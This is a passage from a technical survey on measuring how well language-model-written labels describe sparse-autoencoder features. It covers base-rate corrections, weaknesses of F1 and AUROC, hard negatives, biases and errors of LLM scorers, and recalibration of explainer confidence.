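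On a balanced set, the prior odds of activation, π/(1 − π), are 1. A calibrated probability of 0.90 has odds of 9, so at a base rate of 1% the odds become 9 × 1/99 = 1/11, or a probability of 1/12 (0.083). The same output would mean a probability of 0.50 at a base rate of 10% and 0.009 at 0.1%. For a text to have a 90% chance of activating a feature with a base rate of 1%, the scorer would have to give it about 0.999 on the balanced set.

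A scorer can therefore be perfectly calibrated in the test and extremely overconfident on ordinary text. Each feature needs its own correction. The correction never changes the order of the texts within one feature, so the AUROC stays the same, but it can change the order when a researcher pools features. For example, an output of 0.90 for a feature with a base rate of 10% becomes 0.50, while an output of 0.95 for a feature with a base rate of 0.1% becomes 0.02.

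*Steering LLMs?* applies the same idea to F1, in a method that matches features to the topic tags of posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Some tags are much more common than others, which makes their ordinary F1 scores hard to compare. The corrected score multiplies the number of false positives by a weight:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN), with w = [(1 − π′)/π′] × [π/(1 − π)].

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. For a balanced set and a target base rate of 1%, w is 99. The invented scorer's F1 then falls from 0.923 to 0.263, as it should. The researchers chose a target of 0.1% and ignored tags with too few posts, because the score is unstable with few positive cases.

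Large weights also make the score unreliable when there are few negatives. Suppose a scorer finds 45 of 50 activating texts. With no false positives among 50 random texts, its F1 corrected to a base rate of 1% is 0.947. One false positive lowers it to 0.464, and a second to 0.307. Even zero false positives in 50 texts is weak evidence of high precision, since it is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 6%, which would mean a precision of only 0.14. To be reasonably sure that precision is at least 0.9, a researcher would need about 3,000 random texts with no false positives. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes precision as extremely expensive to evaluate when GPT-4 has to simulate the activations.

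The correction assumes that the texts within each class stay the same and only the proportions of the classes change. If the test includes only the strongest activations but the feature usually fires weakly, the scorer will miss a larger share of activating texts in ordinary use than it did in the test. The correction can't account for this because it uses the scorer's error rates on each class from the test.

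### Why random texts miss broad labels

Huang and colleagues calculated how rarely GPT-4's explanation score, with its five strong and five random excerpts, would expose a label that is too broad. They imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". If the two years are equally common, the label's precision is 0.5. It still predicts the five strong excerpts correctly, so only a random excerpt that contains "2001" can expose the error. If n% of texts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is

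1 − (1 − n%)⁵ ≈ 5n%.

If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance of catching the error is 0.5%. Using 50 random excerpts raises the chance to only 5%, and reaching 95% would take about 3,000 excerpts.

For example, one of Quirke and colleagues' features had perfect scores with a label about the verb "search" and its variants in contexts of looking for something. But the feature doesn't fire on a "Search" in an excerpt that lists book titles.

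### Which metrics notice a wrong label

Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether the metrics can detect labels that are too broad or too narrow. They start with the correct concept for a neuron and mark every input that contains it. In the missing-labels test, they delete each mark with probability one half, which imitates a narrow label such as "dog" for a "pets" neuron. In the extra-labels test, they add marks to random inputs until the number of marks has about doubled, which imitates a broad label such as "animal". A good metric should give the altered marks a lower score than the correct ones.

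Both tests used real neurons from vision and language models and simulated neurons that fire exactly when their concept is present. A metric passed only if its score dropped by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, in over 90% of cases in every version of the tests.

Five of the 18 metrics passed both tests: F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Two of the other 13 were borderline. Accuracy failed both tests. Recall and AUC (the same measure as AUROC) failed the extra-labels test. Precision failed the missing-labels test, and so did the difference between a neuron's average activation with and without the concept. The SASC score of Singh and colleagues closely resembles that difference and shares this weakness.

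Most of the failures come from rare concepts. This table shows how far some of the metrics dropped in the extra-labels test on simulated neurons, depending on the share of inputs that contain the concept:

| Metric | 49.9% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.334 |
| Correlation | 0.478 | 0.167 | 0.148 | 0.147 |
| Accuracy | 0.499 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| AUC | 0.756 | 0.084 | 0.008 | 0.0008 |
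| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 0.493 | 0.029 | 0.003 | 0.0002 |

The extra marks halve precision and leave recall at 1, so F1 falls from 1 to two thirds however rare the concept is. AUC compares random activating inputs with random non-activating ones. When the concept is in 0.1% of inputs, only about one in 1,000 non-activating inputs gets an extra mark, so few of the comparisons change. A label can therefore be wrong about half the texts it fits and still have an AUC close to 1.

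In top-and-random sampling, half the test inputs are among those that produce the strongest activations and the other half are random. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 of each. Correlation passes both tests when all inputs are sampled uniformly but fails the extra-labels test with this sampling. The reasoning about "2001" predicts how often the correlation score should drop when extra marks are added. At a frequency of 1%, the chance that 25 random inputs include at least one extra mark is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%, and the score dropped in 22.6% of the simulations. At 0.1%, the prediction is 2.5% and the result was 2.7%. In most simulations the sample contained no extra marks, so no metric could have detected the error.

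F1 passes the tests only because they apply it to all inputs. On a balanced set with random negatives, the extra marks at a frequency of 1% would lower F1 by about 0.005, compared with 0.333 on all inputs. A study that reports F1 from a balanced set of this kind has the same weakness as one that reports AUC.

The extra-labels test adds inputs at random, which real broad labels don't do, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated it with real broader categories. The results were almost identical. They also measured how well each metric ranked right explanations above wrong ones for neurons with a known function, most of them in the output layers of networks. On a scale where guessing scores about 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1, correlation scored 0.88 with uniform sampling and 0.66 with top-and-random sampling. Precision, which fails the missing-labels test, scored 0.80, almost the same as F1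 at 0.81. A metric that fails one of the tests can evidently still reject many wrong labels, and the researchers point out that passing both doesn't prove a metric is good.

Researchers can include extra activating inputs without this bias if they correct for the sampling. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) does this for human ratings of vision neurons with importance sampling, which picks informative inputs more often and gives each a smaller weight to compensate. The method estimates how well an explanation fits all inputs at about a thirtieth of the cost of uniform sampling.

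### Harder negatives

The difficulty of the negatives matters as well as their number. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the researchers took 100 random features from each of eight language models and tested the labels twice. The negatives were 50 random inactive excerpts in one test and, in the other, inactive excerpts on which a similar feature fires. These are some of the AUROCs with a Qwen model as the explainer and a Mistral model as the scorer:

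| Model with the labelled features | Random negatives | Harder negatives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 |
| Average of all eight models | 0.792 | 0.677 |

Since chance is 0.5, the harder negatives removed about 40% of the labels' average advantage over guessing. The average also fell when the two models swapped roles, from 0.757 to 0.679. With random negatives, Gemma-2-9B has the best labels and GPT-2 ranks near the bottom, but with harder negatives they are level.

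Negatives taken from similar features aren't always harder than random ones. For the 100 features that mattered most to Qwen-2.5-7B's predictions, with Mistral as the explainer, the AUROC was 0.586 with random negatives and 0.625 with negatives from similar features.

Many features have nearly the same description. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* examined 722 features that human experts had labeled and found that 82% shared their exact label with at least one other feature. The experts gave 101 of them the label "plural nouns". These features come from two models and many layers, so some may represent the same concept at different depths, in which case a shared label wouldn't be wrong. Negatives from the same layer are a fairer test, because the label should then distinguish its feature from the others.

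Harder negatives break the assumption behind the odds correction. Suppose a feature fires in 1% of texts, and another 2% are look-alikes, on which only a similar feature fires. A scorer flags 90% of the activating texts, 60% of the look-alikes and 1% of everything else. Its precision would be:

| Texts | Precision |
|---|---|
| Half activating, half random inactive | 0.98 |
| Half activating, half look-alikes | 0.60 |
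| Ordinary text | 0.29 |

Correcting the 0.60 to a base rate of 1% gives 0.015, which is far too low because the formula treats all inactive texts as look-alikes. The same correction works for the 0.98, giving 0.29, but a sample of 50 random negatives would contain only about one look-alike, so the estimate would depend heavily on chance. A better method is to measure the error rate separately for look-alikes and other inactive texts, then weight each rate by that group's share of ordinary text.

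### The share of correct labels

The share of correct labels affects calibration in a similar way. If an explainer gives every label 100% confidence, its ECE is one minus its accuracy, because all the labels fall in one bin with a mean confidence of 1 and a success rate equal to the accuracy. The four activation oracles that Torrielli and colleagues prompted for a numerical confidence come close to this. Their ECEs are all within 0.013 of one minus accuracy, and for Gemma-2-9B, which has an accuracy of 0.217, both values are 0.783.

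The ECE is much lower for Gemma-3-27B, at 0.562, but nearly all of the difference comes from how often the oracles are right. On an easy task with a success rate of 95%, an oracle that always wrote "100" would have an ECE of 0.05. That is lower than the 0.057 for agreement among repeated answers on Qwen3-8B, even though agreement is a far more useful measure of confidence. So comparing ECE between sets with different success rates doesn't show how well a model judges its own answers. The Brier score has the same problem, because a constant confidence of 100% also gives a Brier score of one minus accuracy.

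A researcher can change the success rate of feature labels without changing the explainer. The explainer in the 400-label example had a mean confidence of 0.84 and a success rate of 0.585. If the researcher dropped the features hardest to describe, and 84% of the remaining labels were correct, the average overconfidence could disappear even though the explainer's confidence predicted its mistakes no better than before.

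AUROC is easier to compare, because a constant confidence gets 0.5 at any success rate. But AUROC doesn't show how many of the accepted labels will be correct. Suppose a confidence threshold accepts 60% of correct labels and 20% of incorrect ones:

| Share of all labels that are correct | Share of accepted labels that are correct |
|---|---|
| 20% | 43% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 96% |

The threshold separates correct from incorrect labels equally well in each row. The highest figure, 96%, is only six points above the 90% that accepting every label would have given.

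The odds correction also works for confidence in labels. If a confidence of 0.90 is calibrated on a set where half the labels are correct, it becomes 0.69 in a layer where only 20% are. This assumes that correct labels have the same distribution of confidences in both sets, and that incorrect labels do too. The assumption is doubtful if the new layer has a different kind of error. For example, if its features depend on context that the explainer tends to overlook, incorrect labels may get higher confidence than they did in the calibration set.

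Class balance can also change the share of labels that count as correct. Suppose the invented "stop" feature fires in 0.1% of texts, and another 0.4% contain "stop" but don't make it fire. A scorer that applies the label "the word 'stop'" without mistakes would get an F1 of 0.998 on a balanced set with random negatives, but only 0.33 on ordinary text, where the label's precision is 0.2. With an F1 cutoff of 0.7, the label would count as correct on the balanced set and incorrect on ordinary text.

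Suppose an explainer gives 100 labels a confidence of 90%, and 90 of them pass the balanced test. If 50 of those 90 are too broad in the same way as "the word 'stop'", only 40 labels pass on ordinary text. The ECE rises from 0 to 0.50, although the labels and confidences haven't changed. Calling an explainer well calibrated is therefore incomplete without naming the texts used to judge its labels.

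### What a balanced test is still good for

Testing labels for rare features requires a test set enriched with activating texts. If a feature fires in 0.1% of texts, a random sample of 100 texts has a 90% chance of containing no activating text. A researcher would have to score about 50,000 random texts for each feature to get 50 activating ones.

A balanced test with random negatives can efficiently identify labels that have little to do with their features. Researchers can also use it to compare two explainers on the same features and texts, as long as the explainers don't differ mainly in how broad their labels are. They can keep the classes balanced and still include texts that expose broad labels, such as "the bus stop", if they report the results for each kind of negative separately.

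How much the low precision matters depends on how the label is used. If someone already knows that a feature is active on a text and wants to know whether its label will describe that text, they mainly need recall. A balanced test measures recall directly, provided its activating texts cover the feature's whole range of activations. Someone who uses the label to predict whether the feature will be active on a text needs precision at the feature's real base rate.

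## How do the scorer's errors distort the curve?

The vertical axis of a reliability diagram shows a measured success rate, which can be wrong. A simple rule can grade an oracle's guess at a secret word, but the success rate of feature labels is the share that a scorer passed. The scorer can predict that a feature fires in an excerpt when it doesn't, or miss that it does. If these mistakes push a label's score across the cutoff, a wrong label counts as correct or a correct one as wrong. Some errors are biased in one direction and would recur if the researcher repeated the test, while others are random and change with the sample of texts.

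### A tendency to answer yes

Language models that grade other models' work often approve work they should reject. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had models check feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high school students. Even the best models recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid feedback. If half the feedback were valid, a model with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would approve about 86% of it.

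A scorer's tendency to answer yes makes the success rate of feature labels too high if a researcher asks it directly whether each label is correct, but too low in a detection test. For example, a scorer that answers yes for 96% of activating excerpts and 75% of inactive ones has an accuracy of (0.96 + 0.25)/2 = 0.605 on a balanced set, so even a perfect label would fail at a cutoff of 0.7. Computing AUROC from the scorer's probabilities avoids this problem, provided the tendency raises all the probabilities without changing their order.

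### Vague and partial labels

Random negatives rarely reveal that a label is too broad, and some tests are also lenient because the label doesn't have to identify the words on which the feature fires. In the embedding test of Paulo and colleagues, a small model measures how similar in meaning a label is to each excerpt. One label described verbs, prepositions and adverbs that connect clauses or indicate movement. It scored 0.74 in this test, above the median of about 0.67, because most of the activating sentences mention motion. It scored 0.04 in simulation, where in one passage the feature fired on "to close down" but the scorer picked "waited" and a different "to".

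A label can also pass when it covers only part of what a feature does. Van der Ben and colleagues labelled the same feature of Apertus-8B, a Swiss language model, once on each of four collections of text. The four labels described headings and titles, physical properties of objects, attributed statements, and assembly code. Their simulation scores were 0.68, 0.77, 0.82 and 0.82. Each label may capture something about the feature in its own collection, but none fits the other three collections. With a cutoff of 0.6, all four would count as correct.

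### Misreadings shared by explainer and scorer

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 both to write labels and to test them. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, argue that different models should do the two jobs. An explainer could describe a neuron with a concept it gets wrong, or even in a code that no person could read, and the label would still score well if the scorer interpreted it the same way. Suppose a model uses "palindrome" to mean any rhyme. It labels a rhyme feature "palindromes", and when it scores the label, it picks out the rhyming texts. The label gets a high score, but a person relying on it would look for words like "level".

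This is an argument rather than a measurement, and using two models may not be enough. In their own tests on images, Oikarinen and Weng used a different model for scoring, but both models came from the SigLIP family and could make some of the same errors.

A scorer might also favour labels its own model wrote. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exam questions, cites earlier studies in which judge models overrated their own outputs or those of related models. Van der Ben and colleagues used Gemini Flash to score its own labels and those of GPT-4o-mini, and their data show no obvious sign of this bias. Gemini's labels had slightly lower average simulation scores than GPT-4o-mini's on both models they studied (0.740 against 0.753, and 0.672 against 0.709), and the detection scores were nearly equal. But this doesn't rule out favouritism, because GPT-4o-mini's labels may have been better by more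 than the scores show.

### Different scorers, different success rates

Paulo and colleagues gave the same labels to three scorers. The table shows median scores, with the range of the middle half of the detection scores in brackets:

| Scorer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 (0.58 to 0.87) | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) | 0.29 |
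| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 (0.59 to 0.81) | 0.26 |

With a detection cutoff of 0.70, half of the labels pass with the smallest scorer and more than half with the two stronger ones. Claude's detection scores are more spread out than Llama 70B's, so Claude passes fewer labels at a cutoff of 0.63 and slightly more at 0.85. Replacing one with the other could therefore lower or raise the curve, depending on the cutoff.

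To see which scores agree with people, the team asked human raters to judge how well 81 labels matched particular texts, on a four-point scale. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, but only 0.32 for the embedding test. Fuzzing therefore seems the best substitute for a human rating of this kind. But the top rating only required a label to describe the activation in the text, so an overly broad label could get that rating on every activating text.

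Newer models still have biases when they judge answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) asked eight models which of two answers was better, then swapped the order of the answers. The smallest Qwen3 model reversed its verdict in 32% of cases, while MiniMax's models did so in 12% to 15%. Adding harmless padding to an answer also affected the small model more, with a bias of 0.55 compared with about 0.13 for MiniMax. Feature scorers often judge several excerpts in one prompt, so order could matter there too, even though they don't usually compare two labels.

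### Correcting for a faulty scorer

If a researcher knows how often the scorer makes each kind of mistake, a simple formula can recover the true success rate. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers.

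The formula uses the scorer's sensitivity, which is the share of correct labels it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of wrong labels it rejects. The labels that pass are a mixture of correct ones and wrong ones that the scorer missed, so

observed success rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the same equation and solves it for the true rate:

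true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

A scorer that passes 95% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones flattens the curve. If half the labels are correct, it passes 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 62.5% of all labels. In general, the success rate it reports is 0.30 + 0.65 × the true rate. If it reports 80% and 40% in two confidence bins, the true rates are (0.80 − 0.30)/0.65 = 77% and (0.40 − 0.30)/0.65 = 15%, so a real difference of 62 points appears as 40.

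The scorer flattens the whole curve in this way, because every 10 points of true success add only 6.5 points to the observed rate. A perfectly calibrated explainer would get these results:

| Confidence and true success rate | Observed success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | 0.625 |
| 0.70 | 0.755 |
| 0.90 | 0.885 |

The explainer would look badly underconfident at the low end and very slightly overconfident at 0.90. Lee and colleagues show that the observed success rate is too high when the true rate is below a certain point and too low when it is above it. For this scorer, that point is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.05) = 0.86. Most labels have true success rates below that point, so a scorer that often passes wrong labels can hide overconfidence.

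The earlier example with 400 labels looks worse after this correction:

| Confidence | Success rate from the scorer | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

The overall success rate falls from 0.585 to 0.44 and the ECE rises from 0.255 to 0.40, so the explainer is more overconfident than it seemed. The AUROC also rises, from 0.55 to 0.58, which means the explainer's confidence is a little better at separating correct labels from incorrect ones.

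### The price of the correction

The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a quantity called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula assumes a judge better than random guessing. Even when that holds, a low J magnifies chance errors. In the example, J is 0.65, so an error of 2 points in the observed rate becomes 3 points in the corrected rate. For a judge that passes 96% of valid outputs and rejects 25% of invalid ones, J is 0.21, and the same error becomes nearly 10 points.

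The error rates are also estimates. To measure them, a researcher has people judge whether each label in a sample is correct and compares their judgments with the scorer's. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in these estimates. If people checked 100 correct and 100 wrong labels, the 95% interval around a true rate of 50% would be about 15 points wide for the example scorer and about 44 points wide for the one with a J of 0.21. These widths assume that the scorer has tested an unlimited number of labels, so more automatic scoring can't narrow them. The scorer's mistakes on wrong labels contribute most of the uncertainty, and Lee and colleagues describe how to decide from a small pilot sample which kind of label needs more human checks.

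If the formula gives an impossible result for a large bin, the assumed error rates are probably wrong for that bin. With the example scorer, even a bin with no correct labels should have an observed rate of about 30%, so an observed rate of 20% gives a corrected rate of −15%.

### When errors depend on confidence

The formula above uses the same sensitivity and specificity for every bin. This may be wrong when one model both writes and scores the labels, because the incorrect labels it scores as correct could be the ones it gave the highest confidence when writing them.

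In a hypothetical case, an explainer's confidence is unrelated to correctness, and half the labels are correct in both the low-confidence and high-confidence bins. The scorer passes 95% of correct labels in each bin, but it rejects 85% of the wrong labels with low confidence and only 55% of those with high confidence. It therefore passes 55% of all low-confidence labels and 70% of all high-confidence ones, so confidence seems to predict success. A researcher who corrects both rates using the average specificity of 70% gets 38% and 62%, which widens the false difference from 15 points to 23.

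The scorer's errors can also hide a real relationship between confidence and correctness. If the explainer gives vague labels low confidence and the scorer is lenient towards vague labels, the measured success rate will be too high in the low-confidence bins.

No published study seems to have measured whether a scorer's errors vary with an explainer's confidence. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied a similar problem in which one judge grades the answers of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from a standard benchmark. In mathematics, the J of the judge Mistral Large was 0.40 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.52 for Qwen's. In biology, it was 0.09 for Gemma 3's and 0.38 for Qwen's. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a similar gap in biology, at 0.18 and 0.53. The quality of a judge therefore depends on whose answers it grades, as well as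 on the subject.

Using the same error rates to correct both models' results can reverse a comparison. In one case, the corrected estimate indicated with high confidence that the less accurate model was the better one. In simulations where the true difference between the models was 5 points and J was 0.3 for one and 0.6 for the other, this correction was worse than no correction.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and checking the difference. The same check works for confidence bins. A researcher would need about 35 wrong labels from each of two bins to have an 80% chance of detecting that a scorer rejects 85% of wrong labels in one and 55% in the other. If half the labels are wrong, people would have to check about 70 labels per bin to find that many.

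Prediction-powered inference uses human checks from the same bin, so it doesn't need to assume equal error rates. Suppose a scorer passes 60% of the 160 labels at a confidence of 0.90. People check 40 of the 160 at random and find 18 correct (45%), while the scorer passed 26 of the same 40 (65%). The scorer's pass rate is 5 points higher in the sample than in the whole bin, so the sample probably contains slightly too many good labels. The simplest version of the method subtracts the full 5 points and estimates a success rate of 40%. PPI++, the version that Fiedler tested, adjusts the size of this correction to reduce chance error and was much more stable when the judge was weak.

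### Scores that change from one draw to the next

Even an unbiased scorer would make random errors. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how consistent simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores are when one part of the test changes. They used about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Purity measures whether the texts that activate a feature most strongly are the ones that contain the concept in the label.

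The team varied the setup by using four collections of text, five random draws of activating examples, two explainers, and three rewordings of each label. For each draw, they picked 10 texts at random from the 100 that activated the feature most strongly. Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

Reliability here means the consistency of the scores:

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features).

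The table shows Pythia first and Apertus second in each cell. Slightly negative values mean that the method found no stable differences.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.178 / 0.071 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
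| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a label hardly affects its detection score, changing the explainer affects it moderately, and changing the examples affects it a great deal. Part of the low reliability across text collections may reflect real differences in how a feature behaves, for example between computer code and encyclopedia articles. That explanation doesn't apply to random draws from a single collection, yet on average, fewer than one of the ten features with the highest detection scores in one draw was also in the top ten of another.

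The explainer also wrote a label again for each draw, so some of the variation could come from real differences in label quality. But for one Pythia feature, it wrote exactly the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, in three of the five draws. The simulation scores for those draws were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01, so differences between labels can't explain all of the variation. The detection score was 0.65 each time.

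Random error may not fully explain the near-zero reliability of simulation scores, however. The average simulation score across all the Pythia features ranged from −0.12 in one draw to 0.52 in another. Chance should hardly move an average over more than 200 features, and the five draws rank in the same order for Apertus. Something about each draw probably affected all the features together. Average detection scores barely changed between draws, so this problem doesn't explain the low reliability of detection.

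The small size of the detection test is a more likely explanation. It used about 10 activating and 10 random texts per feature, so a single verdict changed the score by 0.05, which was about the standard deviation between features within a draw. A test with 100 texts of each kind, like the one Paulo and colleagues used, should be more reliable.

### The cap on any correlation

Even a perfect confidence can't predict random error, so an unreliable score limits the correlation that any confidence can have with it. If the random part of the score is unrelated to confidence, then

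observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability.

A reliability of 0.178 caps the correlation between confidence and the score at √0.178 = 0.42, and a reliability of 0.071 caps it at 0.27. Van der Ben and colleagues didn't test any confidence measure, so these caps are inferred from their results and not reported in the paper. Both caps are approximate. The 95% interval for the Apertus reliability (0.071) runs from 0.014 to 0.132, which puts its cap between 0.12 and 0.36. If some of the variation between draws comes from differences in label quality, a confidence measure that tracks those differences could also exceed the cap.

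If the true correlation between confidence and label quality were 0.5, which would make the confidence quite useful, the observed correlation would be only about 0.21 for Pythia and 0.13 for Apertus. An 80% chance of detecting the relation would require about 30 labels if the scores were perfectly reliable, but with these scores it would require about 175 for Pythia and 440 for Apertus.

Pass-or-fail outcomes have the same problem. If random error reverses 30% of the verdicts on both correct and wrong labels, bins with true success rates of 40% and 80% will have observed rates of 46% and 62%. A nearly flat curve may therefore mean either that the confidence is uninformative or that the test is too noisy to show otherwise.

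Repeating the test helps to distinguish these cases. The expected correlation between the scores from two comparable draws equals the reliability, which is about 0.18 for Pythia. If a stated confidence also correlates at 0.18 with the score, it predicts the score as well as running the test again would. The same correlation would be weak if two draws correlated at 0.9. Random error shrinks a correlation towards zero but doesn't reverse it, so it can't explain a confidence that is clearly higher for worse labels.

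### Repeated draws, human checks and known answers

Averaging over several draws reduces random error. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average over k draws as k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r), where r is the reliability of one draw. Ten draws would raise the detection reliability from 0.178 to 0.68 for Pythia and from 0.071 to 0.43 for Apertus, and the caps to 0.83 and 0.66. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take 19 draws for Pythia and 53 for Apertus. The label has to stay fixed while the test texts change, or the average will describe the feature's labels in general rather than the one whose confidence was measured. Averaging doesn't remove bias, so a scorer that passes broad labels too easily will pass them more consistently.

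Using different models to write and score labels reduces the risk of shared misreadings, but adding more scorers helps only if they make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the votes in panels of Qwen3 judges, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes carry about as much information as 1.04 independent votes; at 0.70, they carry about as much as 1.3. A majority vote can't correct a bias that most of the judges share. In *Beyond Consensus*, letting a minority of judges reject an output worked better than majority voting, and a statistical correction based on a small set of human checks worked better still. The correction reduced the largest error in the estimated share of valid outputs to 1.2 percentage points, half that of the best panel.

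Human checks are the most direct way to find bias, but they are slow. A random sample of labels from each of the explainer's confidence bins would include the scorer's confident errors in the right proportion, whereas checking only the cases where the scorer is unsure would miss them. For the graders studied by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, 86% of the stated and token-probability confidences were above 0.8, and fewer than 1% were below 0.2, although about a quarter of the grades were wrong. Most of the errors were therefore among the confident verdicts. The people checking also need to try new texts, such as "the bus stop" for the label "the word 'stop'", because they can misread a handful of examples just as an explainer can.

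Researchers can grade tasks with known answers, such as the secret-word test, without the scorer. But an explainer may be much better at judging its answers to such a task than its labels for real features, so good calibration on the task may not carry over to those labels. Researchers can also test the scorer on features built around a known phrase, like those of Singh and colleagues. They can give it the right label, one that is too broad and one that is too narrow, and measure how often it passes each. This test may still overestimate the scorer's specificity on real features, since an explainer's own mistakes can be subtler and more plausible than errors invented for a test.

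## Can a poor confidence be repaired or replaced?

Once a researcher knows which labels in a sample are correct, they can use that sample to adjust the explainer's confidence in other labels. If labels with 90% confidence are right 60% of the time, the researcher can read every later "90%" as 60%. This adjustment, called recalibration, can correct a confidence that is too high or too low. It can't help much when the explainer gives correct and incorrect labels the same confidence. The researcher then needs a different measure.

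### Four ways to adjust the scale

Torrielli and colleagues applied four recalibration methods to the confidences of their activation oracles. Three of them compute new log odds from the old confidence. The log odds of a confidence p are log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5 and about 2.2 when p is 0.9.

| Method | New log odds | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | old log odds / T | 1 |
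| Platt scaling | a × old log odds + b | 2 |
| Beta calibration | a × log p − b × log(1 − p) + c | 3 |
| Isotonic regression | any function that never decreases | one per step of the function |

Temperature scaling pulls every confidence towards 0.5 if T is above 1 and pushes it away if T is below 1. For the invented explainer with 400 labels, the best-fitting T is about 5.2, which turns 0.9 into 0.60 and 0.7 into 0.54. The ECE falls from 0.255 to 0.011 on the same labels.

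However, temperature scaling can't move a confidence from one side of 0.5 to the other. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" for almost every answer but was right only 22% of the time, so even the highest temperature would leave it far too confident. Temperature scaling lowered its ECE only from 0.789 to 0.455.

Platt scaling solves this problem by adding a constant b, which can bring all the confidences below 0.5. The correction for a different base rate has the same form, with a = 1 and b determined by the two base rates.

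Beta calibration can adjust high and low confidences differently. When p is close to 1, log p barely changes but log(1 − p) changes quickly, so b mainly controls the high confidences. Near 0 the reverse is true, so a mainly controls the low ones. This suits an explainer whose confidence is too high for its best labels but about right for its worst ones. If a and b are equal, the method is the same as Platt scaling.

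Isotonic regression can use the same pool-adjacent-violators algorithm as reliability diagrams. In the 400-label example, it would replace the five confidences with the observed success rates of 0.45, 0.55, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65. The ECE on those labels would be zero, but only because the method copies the chance errors in the success rates.

More flexible methods need more labels of known correctness, though there is no fixed minimum. With 100 labels in the same proportions as the example, the adjusted value for a confidence of 0.9 would have a standard error of about 5 points with temperature scaling and 8 points with isotonic regression. The isotonic value for a confidence of 0.5 would depend on only five labels and have a standard error of 22 points. Isotonic regression needs roughly 100 labels per step to get every step to within about 5 points. With only one or two hundred labels in total,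 temperature or Platt scaling is therefore safer.

### Why the ranking doesn't improve

AUROC depends only on how the confidences rank the labels. If an explainer gives 0.9 to a wrong label and 0.8 to a correct one, an increasing function might turn these into 0.6 and 0.55, but the wrong label still ranks first. In the 400-label example, the AUROC is 0.55 both before and after temperature scaling. The Brier score improves from 0.311 to 0.241, which is barely better than the 0.243 from giving every label the average success rate as its confidence.

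There are two small exceptions. Isotonic regression can give different confidences the same value, which turns some wrongly ordered pairs into ties. In Platt scaling, *a* can be negative, which reverses the whole ranking. The numbers written by the Qwen3.6-27B oracle had an AUROC of 0.404, so reversing them would give 0.596, which is still a weak signal. Neither exception adds information about which answers are right.

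### Near-zero error on familiar words

Torrielli and colleagues fitted each method on half of their data and tested it on the other half. They divided the data in two ways. A random split puts answers about all 20 secret words in both halves, while a split by word fits the method on ten words and tests it on the other ten. This table shows the ECE of the written number before and after isotonic regression:

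| Oracle | Random split | Split by word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.579 → 0.007 | 0.691 → 0.217 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.744 → 0.017 | 0.740 → 0.028 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.789 → 0.013 | 0.852 → 0.139 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.566 → 0.009 | 0.512 → 0.109 |

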